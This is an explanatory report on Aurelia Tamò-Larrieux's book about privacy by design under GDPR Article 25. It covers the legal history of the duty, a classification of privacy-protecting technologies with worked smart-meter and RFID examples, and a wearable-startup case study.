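# Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux's "Designing for Privacy and its Legal Framework" (2018)

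## The book and its account of data protection law

*Designing for Privacy and its Legal Framework* is a monograph by Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, a legal scholar then at the University of Zurich. Springer published it in November 2018 as volume 40 of its Law, Governance and Technology Series. The book is about privacy by design, the broad idea that computer systems should be built with privacy protection from the start. The 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main statute on personal information, made a version of this idea a legal duty when it began to apply in May 2018.

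Lawyers and engineers both work on privacy, but they tend to mean different things by it. Tamò-Larrieux compares how the two fields define the problem and what they try to achieve, and asks how legal rules and protective technology can work together. Her own background covers both fields. According to Robohub's profile *Aurelia Tamò*, her doctoral project at Zurich dealt with technical measures for data protection, and she was a guest researcher at ETH Zurich's Institute for Pervasive Computing and at Harvard. The book has eleven chapters. The early ones cover the reasons for protecting privacy and the law, the middle ones classify protective technologies and match them with legal principles, and the late ones discuss an imaginary startup with a wearable device and the obstacles it would face. The journal *sui generis* later published an open-access extract, *Excerpt of «Designing for Privacy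 and its Legal Framework»* (2019).

Tamò-Larrieux sets her analysis in the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and network connections. Ziegeldorf (2015) describes them as uniquely identifiable things that can collect, store, process and communicate information about themselves and their surroundings. Her three cases are radio tags, smart energy systems and fitness wearables. Such objects are awkward for data protection because they work unnoticed. A website can interrupt a visitor with a notice, but an electricity meter in a cupboard has no screen that anyone looks at, and a tag in a jacket has no screen at all. A guest in a house full of sensors never agreed to the data collection. The GDPR gives ticking a box as one example of valid consent, but these objects often have no place to display one.

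The data also reveal more than the sensor measures. According to *IoT Data Privacy*, a fitness tracker could show that its wearer was stressed at a particular moment, and a smart meter could show a household's habits. *The Quest for Privacy in the Consumer IoT* describes equipment that remains in place for years or decades, sometimes where nobody can reach it, and that is hard to patch because it is online too briefly or has too little computing power. A careless design choice may therefore last as long as the device, which is a good practical reason to care about design.

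### Basic terms and four groups of principles

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. So a radio tag's serial number can be personal data if somebody can link it to the person carrying the tag. Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details so that the data can be linked to a person only with separately kept information. For example, a fitness company might store heart rates under random numbers and keep the list that matches numbers to customers on another system. The heart rates are still personal data. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information.

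A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud host does. "Technical and organisational measures" is the GDPR's phrase for both technological safeguards, such as encryption, and organisational ones, such as staff roles and impact assessments. Tamò-Larrieux uses "technical tools" more narrowly, for technologies that protect privacy.

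She sorts the legal principles into four groups. The headings are hers; the GDPR provisions given here are illustrations.

- Legality of data processing: whether an organisation may use the data at all. Article 6 requires one of six legal grounds, such as consent or the performance of a contract, and Article 5 limits use to specified purposes.
- Design of data processing systems: Article 25, the subject of most of what follows, and Article 32 on security.
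- Rights of individuals: Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, and Article 17 lets them demand erasure in certain circumstances.
- Compliance and enforcement: Article 5(2) obliges controllers to be able to demonstrate that they follow the principles, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing.

The duty to design a system that respects data protection depends on the other groups, which contain most of what data protection requires. For example, if customers have a right to erasure, somebody has to build a database that allows a single customer's records to be deleted.

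### What Article 25 requires

*Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) contains a close reading, independent of the book, of the three paragraphs of Article 25 of the GDPR. Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, published it nine months before the GDPR began to apply.

Paragraph 1 sets out the duty of data protection by design. The controller must adopt appropriate technical and organisational measures that carry out the data protection principles effectively, and must build the necessary safeguards into the processing. The paragraph gives only one example of a measure, pseudonymisation, and one of a principle, data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose needs). Bygrave takes the principles to be mainly those of Article 5, which also cover fairness, transparency, accuracy, storage time and security. The duty applies both when the controller decides on the means of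 processing and during the processing itself.

This duty has limits, because the controller may take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's rights. According to Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021), in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, high risk, a sensitive context and "unreasonable" purposes call for extra measures, while high cost and a limited scope of processing reduce the burden. On that reading, a firm whose wristband counts steps has a lighter duty than one whose wristband checks for signs of heart disease, even if the two wristbands contain much the same parts. A controller need not spend disproportionately if a cheaper measure is also effective, but cost does not justify an ineffective measure.

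Paragraph 2 requires data protection by default. Unless the user changes the setting, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data. In particular, default settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A running app would plainly breach this rule if it made every new user's routes public unless they changed the setting.

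Paragraph 2 does not repeat the limiting factors of paragraph 1, and Bygrave reads its by-default duty as apparently unqualified. He sums up the duty's aim as keeping data "lean and locked up". He also distinguishes the by-design duty, which is largely about following a process, from the by-default duty, which is about a result. If so, a regulator should find the by-default duty easier to check, since anyone can take a device out of its box and look at the settings.

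Paragraph 3 lets a controller use an approved certification as "an element" in demonstrating compliance, so a certificate helps but is not sufficient proof.

All of this binds controllers, but not manufacturers as such. A company that sells a fitness band and runs the online account that receives the readings is a controller because it decides what happens to them. A company that designs the sensor inside the band but never sees a reading generally is not. Only Recital 78 addresses such companies, and recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, create no duties of their own. According to the text reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, producers of products, services and applications "should be encouraged" to consider the right to data protection during design and development and, taking account of current technology, to enable controllers and processors to meet their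 obligations. Under the recital, public tenders should also take the principles of data protection by design and by default into consideration.

The EU's lawmakers seem to have expected controllers to put pressure on their suppliers. Controllers may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and Bygrave infers that the duty should also pass "upstream" to technology developers. But he doubts that controllers always have the market power for this. A small firm choosing among three ready-made sensor modules has to take the privacy features it is given. The design stage in Article 25 also begins only when the controller chooses its means of processing, which may be long after the engineers have finished the device. Regulators had taken a broad view of who counts as a controller in the Internet of Things, but even a broad view leaves out the bodies that write the internet's technical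 standards.

### How the duty entered the law

In the 1960s, architects used the phrase "privacy by design" when discussing houses. *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (Dewitte, 2023) traces the modern idea to computer scientists. In the early 1980s, David Chaum developed methods for anonymous communication and untraceable payment, and research of this kind later became known as privacy-enhancing technologies. Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, popularised "privacy by design" in 2009 with seven principles. As *Exploring the Relationships between Privacy by Design Schemes and Privacy Laws* (2022) summarises them, they include acting before harm occurs, protecting people automatically, and securing data from collection to destruction. In 2010, the world's data protection commissioners unanimously endorsed the idea.

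European law already contained part of what is now called data protection by design. Article 17 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, obliged controllers to take technical and organisational measures against loss, alteration and unauthorised access, and Recital 46 called for such measures both when the system is designed and when data are processed. The wording is close to that of Article 25 of the GDPR, but the goal was only security, and even a perfectly secure system can collect far too much data. Dewitte cites Tamò-Larrieux's book on the Directive's narrower goal.

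German law went further by calling for designs that used as little personal data as possible, from 1997 for online services and from 2001 for systems handling personal data generally. Dewitte notes that these rules did not depend on anyone being a controller, so they did not rely on the assumption that controllers design their own systems.

In *I v Finland* (2008), a woman with HIV suspected that colleagues at the hospital where she was both an employee and a patient had read her file. She could not prove it, because the hospital's register recorded only the five most recent consultations. Finnish law offered compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough and that she was entitled to "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access. The judges never mentioned privacy by design, but she had lost in the Finnish courts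 because the register's design left her without proof. Bygrave is cautious about extending the ruling beyond health data and confidentiality, though he sees little reason to limit it to them.

During the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament wanted the design duty to cover processors too and to make no allowance for cost, but the final Article 25 leaves out processors and allows for cost.

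### Whether privacy by design is wider than Article 25

Tamò-Larrieux argues that privacy by design goes beyond the GDPR. Her third chapter sets out four perspectives on why privacy deserves protection: individual and collective, regulatory, market, and technical. Her claim would fail if Article 25 covered everything that matters under all four.

The individual and collective perspective includes three ideas: restricting access to information, controlling information about oneself, and letting information flow only in ways that suit the setting it came from. Article 25 covers restriction well and control reasonably well, since controllers must design for people's rights. It covers the collective side less well. If a utility publishes energy use street by street, so that no reading can be traced to a household, the figures might still show that one street is empty on weekdays. The residents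 have an interest in keeping that private. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, but a designer who cared about privacy would still hesitate to release the figures.

The regulatory perspective weighs the costs of privacy violations against the benefits of protection, and includes the interests of consumers. If a home camera stores its recordings on a memory card and sends nothing to its maker, the maker is not a controller. An owner who films guests in the living room is engaged in household activity, to which the GDPR does not apply. Article 25 therefore binds neither of them, although whether the camera has a visible recording light is a question of privacy by design.

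On the market perspective, people can buy and sell privacy, and companies can use design to compete for customers. Any manufacturer can compete this way, whether or not it is a controller, but such competition is a weak basis for protecting privacy. NBER's *The Economics of Privacy* reports that a market for the right to privacy may not solve the problem even with clear property rights and low transaction costs. Bygrave thinks Article 25 could create a new market in which controllers, rather than consumers, shop for protective technology. In 2017, however, he found no thriving supply of that technology, and he found that many powerful buyers had business models that conflicted with protecting privacy.

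Engineers often equate privacy by design with particular technologies. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, rejects both this view and lawyers' habit of treating the idea as a general principle. It describes a process that has technical and organisational parts and needs defined goals, methods and ways of evaluating the outcome. Article 25 of the GDPR leaves the choice of methods open.

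The claim is therefore right about scope, since privacy by design can extend to people and information that Article 25 misses, but it is much less clear that privacy by design is stricter. Cavoukian held that her principles "significantly raise the bar" above ordinary legal norms. Bygrave replies that she was probably comparing them with the fair information practices typical of American law, and that the GDPR's standards are more demanding, so Article 25 might be about as strict. Article 25 also covers some matters beyond privacy, so the two ideas overlap but neither fully contains the other. The right to take one's data to a competing service, for example, has at least as much to do with competition as with privacy.

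A more basic objection comes from Pohle (2019), whose *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* compares the phrase "privacy by design" to "democracy by design", which means little until somebody specifies direct or representative democracy. By that standard, no one can say how broad privacy by design is without first defining privacy. Tamò-Larrieux's four perspectives at least set out the competing definitions, which most uses of the slogan do not.

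### Who chooses the technology

She also claims that the law delegates technical protection to developers. Article 25 supports this, since it names one technique and otherwise requires whatever is "appropriate". Tamò-Larrieux and two co-authors later wrote that the article can be seen as a "hollow norm", because it covers all the GDPR's principles, and that controllers must ensure that their engineers implement adequate solutions. In effect, the legislature leaves the choice to the controller, which leaves it to its engineers. The engineers know most about the options but have no duty under Article 25 themselves.

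There are decent reasons for drafting a law this way. The GDPR's protection is meant to be technologically neutral, and a list of approved techniques would soon be outdated. The principles also require judgement. As Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues put it, the answer to a data protection question is usually "yes, but" or "no, but", so several implementations can be acceptable.

Bygrave finds the language of Article 25 vague and complex, with little authoritative guidance on how far the measures must go or how to choose them. He expects the generality of paragraph 1 to make tough penalties hard to impose. The article does not indicate how it bears on other parts of the GDPR, such as the rules on fines and on notifying people of a data breach. Recital 78 leaves unclear how much weight public buyers should give to the principles. He thinks the worst effect is on the people who build systems, because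 the wording functions as a form of encryption for anyone without legal training. Ari Waldman, whom Dewitte counts among the harshest critics, considers the provision so vague that it is meaningless.

That goes too far for the default duty, which is fairly concrete, but the complaint about method has lasted. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (2025), a conference paper from ETH Zurich, still starts from the fact that legislation does not specify how to achieve privacy by design. Bygrave himself thinks it is unreasonable to expect Article 25 to be that detailed. He values the article for keeping privacy in controllers' minds and starting a conversation with engineers, and looks elsewhere for detailed guidance. Tamò-Larrieux wants that guidance too, but she also argues that policymakers must change how they design the rules.

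## The book's classification of privacy technologies

In chapter 6, Tamò-Larrieux sorts technical tools for protecting privacy into four classes. Security tools keep outsiders away from data, and anonymity tools weaken the link between data and a person. Autonomy tools give people some control over their data, and transparency tools show them what happens to it.

Tamò-Larrieux's three case studies come earlier, in chapter 4, which describes protective tools for radio tags, smart meters and fitness wearables. The classes and their subdivisions are hers, but matching the case-study tools to the classes is partly this report's interpretation, and most of the small examples below are illustrations added here.

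### Security

Security has five subdivisions, and a fitness band that sends a pulse reading of 62 to its maker's server could use all of them. Confidentiality tools, such as encryption, make the reading unreadable in transit. Integrity and authentication tools let the server detect if someone has changed 62 to 162 or if the message came from a different device. Certificates and key infrastructures let the band check that an encryption key really belongs to the maker. Secure communication architectures combine these tools into a protected connection, and intrusion controls monitor for break-ins.

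None of this protects the wearer from the maker, which can decrypt the pulse data and use it as it likes. An observer who can't read the messages may also learn something from their timing.

Talos, one of the tools Tamò-Larrieux discusses for wearables, protects data from the device's maker by letting a server run queries on data it cannot read. CryptDB, an earlier system, did the same for web applications, but it relied on a trusted intermediary with access to the keys and the readable data, and its encryption was too demanding for small devices. Talos adapts the design to devices with little memory, bandwidth and battery power.

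Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute with data without decrypting it. Suppose the wearer of a fitness tracker walks 4,000 steps on Monday and 6,000 on Tuesday. The wearer's device encrypts both numbers before uploading them. When the wearer asks for the total, the server combines the encrypted values using an operation that has the same effect as adding the originals. It sends back the result, still encrypted, and the wearer's phone decrypts it to 10,000.

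Answering other questions reveals more to the server. To find the days with more than 8,000 steps, it needs encrypted values that keep the order of the originals, so it learns which days were the most active. The approach also suits only companies willing to go without reading their customers' data, which excludes much of the market.

### Anonymity

Randomisation, the first kind of anonymity tool, adds noise to data. If a company raises or lowers each customer's recorded weight by a random amount, the errors roughly cancel out in an average over ten thousand people, but any single weight is unreliable. The protection weakens if the company releases the same weight many times with new noise each time, because anyone can then average the releases to estimate the true weight.

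Generalisation replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 34 with "30–39", until each record looks like several others. This hides which record belongs to whom. But if everyone in a group of matching records has a heart condition, an employer who knows that a worker is in that group still learns the diagnosis.

Multiple identities keep a person's activities separate. In a report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) describe attribute-based credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. For example, a government could issue a signed credential that contains a date of birth, and the holder could use it to prove to a shop that she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday. The shop also could not use the credential to link her visits. This makes it hard to cancel a single credential,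 since cancelling it requires some way to recognise it.

Communication obfuscation hides who is in contact with whom, for instance by sending messages through a chain of relays. It does not hide the sender's name if the message itself contains it.

#### Adding up meter readings

Smart meters are a good test for this class because utilities have a legitimate need for the data to forecast demand and detect fraud, but frequent readings also show what people do at home. Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss (2011), in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, mention proposals for a reading about every 15 minutes. They add that people can switch off a mobile phone for a while, but can't easily hide their electricity use.

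Tamò-Larrieux distinguishes two ways of combining the readings. Temporal aggregation adds up one household's consumption over a longer period, such as a month, which is enough for a simple bill. The total doesn't reveal what time the residents cook, though a very low total may still show that they were away. Spatial aggregation adds up the readings of many households at one moment to give the total a grid operator needs.

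If the utility adds up the readings for spatial aggregation, it sees every reading first. Kursawe and colleagues avoid this by having each meter add a secret number, or mask, to its reading. The masks sum to zero, so they disappear from the total. The following figures, in watts, illustrate this.

| Meter | True reading | Secret mask | Number sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 300 | +70 | 370 |
| B | 500 | −120 | 380 |
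| C | 200 | +50 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The utility receives 370, 380 and 250, and learns only the true total of 1,000.

The meters can produce such masks without anyone knowing all of them. In one of the paper's four protocols, each pair of meters shares a secret from which both derive the same number, which one meter adds and the other subtracts. In the example, A could add 100 and B subtract it, C could add 30 and A subtract it, and C could add 20 and B subtract it. The masks would then be +70, −120 and +50. Real masks would be far larger than the readings, because a small mask would reveal roughly how much power a home uses.

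The meters also need new masks for each reading. If A kept its mask of +70 and somebody switched on a 2,000-watt kettle, the number it sent would jump from 370 to 2,370, revealing the kettle's use to the utility.

Hoepman (2017) points out in *Privacy Friendly Aggregation of Smart Meter Readings, Even When Meters Crash* that such schemes usually need every meter to respond. If C fails in the example, the utility receives 370 and 380, which add up to 750, although A and B used 800. With masks of realistic size, the result would be meaningless. Hoepman's protocols tolerate a fixed number of failures but require many more messages between meters, and he did not build or test them.

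Even a correct total can reveal an individual reading. If A and B tell the utility their readings, it can subtract them from 1,000 to find C's. Hoepman also shows that overlapping totals can reveal a reading. Suppose consumption stays constant while the utility learns that A and B together use 800 watts, B and C use 700, and A and C use 500. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 1,000, which is twice B's reading, so the utility can tell that B uses 500 watts. A designer therefore has to control which totals the utility may request, as well as how the meters calculate them.

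#### Hiding a runner's location

A running app that looks for the nearest drinking fountain needs only an approximate location. With location cloaking, the phone sends its position to a trusted intermediary, which draws an area around it large enough to contain, say, 20 users. The app's server receives only the area and returns every fountain in it, and the phone picks the nearest.

The intermediary still knows where everyone is. The area may also reveal too much if all 20 people are in the same clinic, and a series of areas over an hour can narrow down the runner's route. Tamò-Larrieux also cites a different method, which sends false positions along with the true one. The false positions stay still now and then, as a real person would, because constant movement is easy to recognise as fake.

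#### When coded data are personal data

In September 2025, seven years after the book, the EU Court of Justice clarified the legal effect of pseudonymisation in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information that linked the two. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told these people that Deloitte would receive their data.

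The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. They remained personal data for the SRB, which could identify the people concerned. Whether they are personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte depends on whether it has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. But the duty to inform people arises when the organisation collects the data, and the Court judged it from the SRB's point of view. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

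So if the fitness company that stores heart rates under random numbers passes them to a laboratory, it should tell its customers. For the laboratory, the heart rates may not be personal data, provided that it cannot identify the wearers. This is a stronger incentive to pseudonymise than the book could have assumed. But it depends on what else the file contains, since times and running routes may identify a wearer without a name.

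### Autonomy

The book divides autonomy tools into three kinds. Access and permission controls determine who may use data or a device. Tamò-Larrieux discusses a standard for electronic devices in power grids that does this with user names, passwords and different levels of authorisation. Disposal control presumably concerns power over data after disclosure, since it has a separate heading from deletion control. "Sticky policies", rules that travel with the data, would be an example. Deletion controls let people have their data erased.

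All three protect people against uses of their data they did not choose, but only if they make the effort to choose. All three also depend on the recipient's cooperation, because somebody who has already copied a file can ignore both the policy attached to it and the request to delete it.

Protecting privacy can take a lot of effort, as it does with radio tags. The simplest tag broadcasts its serial number to any scanner nearby, so a stranger could find out what is in someone's handbag or track them through town by the tags in their shoes. *The Blocker Tag* (Juels, Rivest and Szydlo, 2003) compares several defences.

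A shop can permanently disable, or "kill", a tag at the checkout. This is simple and works well, but the owner loses the tag's other uses, such as proving a purchase or showing whether a recall affects the product. The proposed kill command also had an eight-bit password, which allows only 256 possibilities. A foil-lined wallet can shield banknotes from scanners, but foil is impractical for shielding a coat while someone is wearing it. Carrying a transmitter that jams scanners may be illegal, and the jamming disrupts every legitimate scanner nearby.

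The paper itself proposes a cheap "blocker tag" that blocks scanners more selectively. A scanner can communicate with only one tag at a time, so it works out the serial numbers bit by bit. It requests the first bit, and if some tags send 0 and others send 1, it follows each branch in turn. In the paper's three-bit example, it finds the tags 001, 011 and 110. A blocker tag sends both 0 and 1 at every step, so all eight possible numbers seem to be present. Real serial numbers have at least 64 bits, and the scanner would never get through them all. The blocker can also block only certain numbers, such as those reserved for goods that customers have already bought, so that the shop can still scan its shelves. However, shoppers have to remember to carry the tag, and a vandal could use one to paralyse a checkout.

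#### The hash lock

Weis, Sarma and colleagues (2004), in *Security and Privacy Aspects of Low-Cost Radio Frequency Identification Systems*, proposed a lock inside the tag itself. It uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. In the basic version:

1. The owner chooses a secret key, calculates its hash and stores the hash on the tag.
2. The locked tag answers every scanner with this hash instead of its serial number.
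3. The owner's scanner looks up the key that belongs to the hash and sends it to the tag.
4. The tag calculates the hash of the key. If it matches the stored one, the tag unlocks and transmits its serial number.

A stranger with a scanner can't find out what the object is, but the locked tag always sends the same response, which can serve as an identifier. Two shops could record it from the same jacket and conclude that the same person had visited both. If one of them also recorded a card payment, they would have the person's name as well.

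Weis and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which the tag picks a new random number each time and sends it with a hash of that number and its serial number, so every answer looks different. The owner's scanner has to try the serial numbers it knows until one matches. This works for a small number of tags, as in a wardrobe, but is slow for the many tags in a warehouse.

Juels and colleagues considered the hash lock effective but inconvenient because people would have to manage keys for many objects and might not know which ones contain tags. They also expected cryptography to remain too expensive for a five-cent tag in the near future. Juels and Weis (2006) later analysed hash locks formally and suggested improvements.

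### Transparency and organisational measures

The fourth class contains tools for visualising privacy, tools that give insight into the logic of data processing, and impact assessments and notices. A fitness app might use an icon to show that it shares heart rates with an insurer, and explain why it rated last night's sleep as poor. Objects without a screen may need a notice on a wall. The European Commission's 2009 recommendation on radio tags, which Tamò-Larrieux discusses, called for signs that identify the operator and a point of contact.

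These tools protect against secret or incomprehensible processing, but they don't stop the processing itself. Danezis and colleagues note that there is little use in informing people who have no reasonable means of control, or in asking for consent from people who have no information. Transparency can also create new risks. To prove how it handles data, a company generally has to keep logs, and these can be sensitive themselves, such as a log of everyone who opened a patient's file.

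Impact assessments are an odd fit among technical tools because they are an organisational measure. People describe the planned processing, judge the risks and decide on safeguards, and may use software to help. Tamò-Larrieux also covers these assessments in her case study of smart meters. An EU task force wrote a template for energy companies, then revised it after Europe's data protection authorities found the first version unclear, flawed in its method and lacking in content specific to the sector. The book doesn't discuss the training of developers or the new profession of privacy specialists until chapter 10.

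Separating staff from technology makes the classification tidier but leaves out much of what makes a tool work. Access controls achieve little if the whole support team shares one password. Someone in the organisation also has to be responsible for selecting, configuring and maintaining suitable techniques, which ENISA's *Promoting Data Protection by Design* describes as part of putting the principles into practice.

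### Comparison with strategies and protection goals

Danezis and colleagues present eight design strategies that Hoepman had derived from data protection law. Four concern the data: minimise it, hide it from view, keep it in separate places, and aggregate it to reduce detail. The other four concern the process: inform people, give them control, enforce a privacy policy, and demonstrate compliance.

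The same report describes six protection goals, the properties a system should have. Three come from computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The others are specific to privacy. Unlinkability means that nobody can connect data from different contexts, transparency that people can understand the processing, and intervenability that they can step in and correct or stop it. An approximate comparison looks like this:

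| Tamò-Larrieux's class | Closest protection goals | Closest design strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity | Hide, enforce |
| Anonymity | Unlinkability | Minimise, hide, aggregate |
| Autonomy | Intervenability | Control |
| Transparency | Transparency | Inform, demonstrate |
| No clear equivalent | Availability | Separate |

The last row covers availability, which means that data and services are there when people need them. None of the headings in chapter 6 mentions it, although the failed meter that spoils the total and the vandal at the checkout are both availability problems.

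Separation, by contrast, is missing because it is a decision about how to build the system, such as keeping sleep data on the phone and payment data on a server, and no single technology achieves it. Minimisation is also largely a design decision, since the best way to protect voice recordings may be to leave out the microphone. Danezis and colleagues place strategies at the start of development and specific technologies at the implementation stage. A developer who starts with a list of tools could easily end up encrypting data that the product never needed.

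Porcedda (2019), in *‘Privacy by Design’ in EU Law*, compares these goals with LINDDUN, a method that starts from threats to privacy. LINDDUN distinguishes "hard" privacy, where people disclose as little as possible and need not rely on the controller, from "soft" privacy, where they have disclosed data and must trust the controller. The book's security class covers both. Talos comes close to hard privacy because the server cannot read the data, while ordinary encryption between a band and its maker still requires the wearer to trust the maker.

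Porcedda also finds a conflict between goals. LINDDUN's goals include plausible deniability, the ability to deny an action without anyone being able to prove otherwise, so it treats proof of who did what as a threat. Such proof can threaten a whistleblower, but a customer whose data a company has sold wants it to use against the company. Porcedda attributes the problem to a failure to separate two rights in EU law, respect for private life and the protection of personal data. The same authentication tool can therefore help or harm people depending on whose actions it records, and classifying tools by technology alone does not show which it will do.

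ENISA's more recent *Data Protection Engineering* (2022) has a separate chapter on data masking and computing with protected data, which includes homomorphic encryption and synthetic data. Chapter 6 of the book has no such heading, although Talos and the masked meter readings would both belong under it. That heading seems to suit them better than security or anonymity, because Talos and the masking are both meant to give a useful answer from data that nobody else can read.

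## How the book connects legal principles to engineering choices

Tamò-Larrieux organises a developer's choice of which tools to use, and when, around the four phases of the data life cycle: collection, analysis, implementation or use, and erasure or recycling. Chapter 1 sorts privacy concerns by phase. Chapter 7 sets out the legal principles for each phase, followed by the technical tools.

The phases suit both professions because engineers already draw diagrams of where data go, and lawyers can ask what permits each arrow. Going phase by phase also shows that one principle can require quite different work at different times. For example, purpose limitation requires a company that makes fitness bands to state, at collection, why it wants heart rates. During analysis, somebody has to check each new query against that statement. In use, the stated purpose may rule out sending the results to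 an insurer, and once that purpose ends, the company no longer has a reason to keep the data.

Real products also don't follow the neat sequence that a life cycle suggests. A company that reuses old readings for a new project is in effect collecting data again, but without a sensor or a consent screen. Analysis also creates personal data that nobody collected, such as a guess that a wearer is pregnant. A team that checked its legal grounds only in the first phase would miss both the reuse and the new data.

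### How much guidance the law gives

Chapter 8 examines how much guidance regulation gives on each class of tool, on balancing costs, and on default settings. The table uses the text of the GDPR to illustrate how one might assess that guidance for the four classes.

| Class of tool | What the GDPR mentions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Encryption, recovery after an incident, regular testing | How strong the encryption must be |
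| Anonymity | Pseudonymisation, and an exemption for anonymous information | How much noise or generalisation makes data anonymous |
| Autonomy | Withdrawing consent as easily as giving it, and a machine-readable copy of one's data | How to offer either on a device without a screen |
| Transparency | Standardised icons, and information about the logic of some automated decisions | Which icons to use, and how much explanation is enough |

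Security gets the most detail, and regulators enforced it early. In *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures in the Process of Data Privacy*, Klymenko, Kosenkov and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of fines up to 2019 in which poor security measures were the largest category, with 59 fines. They also cite a study that identified eight technical measures in the GDPR, and note that finding even those takes a thorough knowledge of the law. *Data Protection by Design*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB, reports that Efstratios Koulierakis's doctoral dissertation on Article 25 also found the wording very open-ended.

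The law lets a company choose the cheaper of two effective measures. Suppose keeping all readings on the band adds €4 to each unit, while storing them on a server under random numbers adds 20 cents. If the danger is an outsider who steals only the readings, both measures may work, and the startup can choose the cheaper one. But random numbers don't protect against an employee who can open both the readings and the list of names. The company therefore has to decide first which dangers to guard against, and the GDPR gives only general guidance on that.

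The rule for default settings is firmer, but it depends on the purpose, which the company defines. A fitness band sold for counting steps doesn't need location data, but the same band does if it is sold for mapping runs. Purposes must be specific and legitimate, which prevents the worst abuses, but a broader product description can still justify collecting more data by default.

### Parallel, related and differing aims

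Chapter 8 then sorts legal and technical aims into "parallel", "related" and "differing" approaches. Only these names are public, so the definitions here are a working interpretation. Two aims are parallel if achieving the technical one largely achieves the legal one. They are related if they overlap but the two fields judge success differently. An aim is differing if it has no real counterpart in the other field.

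On this reading, the legal and engineering goals for security are parallel. Article 32 of the GDPR adopts computer security's three goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A lawyer and an engineer who inspect the band's encrypted connection want the same result, though they may disagree about how much is at stake. A leak of 50 customers' readings could be a minor problem for the company but a disaster for the one customer whose employer sees them, and the relevant risk under the GDPR is the customer's.

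Data minimisation raises a related issue. An engineer can count how many readings a system collects. One pulse reading per second makes 86,400 a day, and hourly averages reduce that to 24. But the legal question is whether the purpose requires even those 24, which the count doesn't establish. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues draw a similar distinction among the GDPR's basic principles. They describe integrity and confidentiality as technical requirements, whereas limiting collection to what a purpose needs involves striking a balance.

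In data protection law, fairness covers such matters as misleading people or using their data against them in ways they could not expect. When computer scientists measure fairness, they usually check whether a system works equally well for different groups. A pulse sensor that is as accurate on dark skin as on light skin would pass that test, even if the company secretly sold the readings to insurers. Transparency tools could reveal the sale, but if the sale itself is unfair, the remedy is to stop selling the readings.

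If this interpretation is right, the three relations indicate how much legal help a team needs. When the aims are parallel, engineers can mostly work from technical standards. When they are related, engineers need someone to give them a precise purpose. When they differ, the company has to decide whether to build the feature.

### Alice and the startup

In chapter 9, a startup launches a smart wearable and a customer, Alice, uses it. The startup collects data from the website, the device and third parties, analyzes it, and sends Alice the results. Finally, her data and account are deleted. Tamò-Larrieux applies privacy by design and by default to each phase. The specific data, tools and settings below are illustrations.

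Collection begins when Alice orders the band, giving the startup her name and address and a payment company her card number. Once she puts it on, the band records her pulse and movements. The startup first needs a legal basis for using this data. The contract of sale covers using her address for delivery, but her pulse readings are probably health data, for which the GDPR generally requires a stronger basis, such as explicit consent. The startup could store the readings under a random number, separately from the shop account, and leave location recording off by default.

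Her age could matter too. If Alice were 14 and the startup relied on her consent, she could give it herself in Belgium, where the age limit is 13, but not in France, where it is 15. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues point out that a manufacturer facing different national rules can either design for the strictest one or build variants.

In the analysis phase, the startup turns pulse and movement into a sleep score. The main principle is purpose limitation, since Alice's consent to a sleep score doesn't cover a search for signs of heart disease. Her phone could calculate the score itself and upload only the result, say 71 out of 100. The setting that lets the startup use her readings for product research would stay off unless she turned it on.

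Next, the app shows Alice her score and sends her warnings. Transparency requires that she can find out what the startup does with her readings, and her right of access lets her ask for a copy. A screen could show which readings lowered her score to 71, and a privacy icon, one of the tools in ENISA's 2022 overview, could mark any figure the startup sends to another company. By default, nobody else would see her profile. Her locked phone would show "new message" rather than "irregular heartbeat", in case a colleague sees it.

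When Alice closes her account, copies of her data may remain on the band, her phone, the server and its backups, and with other companies. The relevant principles are storage limitation and the right to erasure. If the startup has encrypted each customer's readings with a separate key, it can make even the backups of Alice's readings unreadable by destroying all copies of her key. It may have to keep her invoice for tax purposes. The startup could also make detailed readings expire after 30 days by default, without Alice having to ask.

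Erasure is easy to put off because a product works without it, but inadequate measures can lead to fines. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues give the example of a property company that the Berlin data protection authority fined in 2019 over records such as salary statements and contracts. The company contested the fine.

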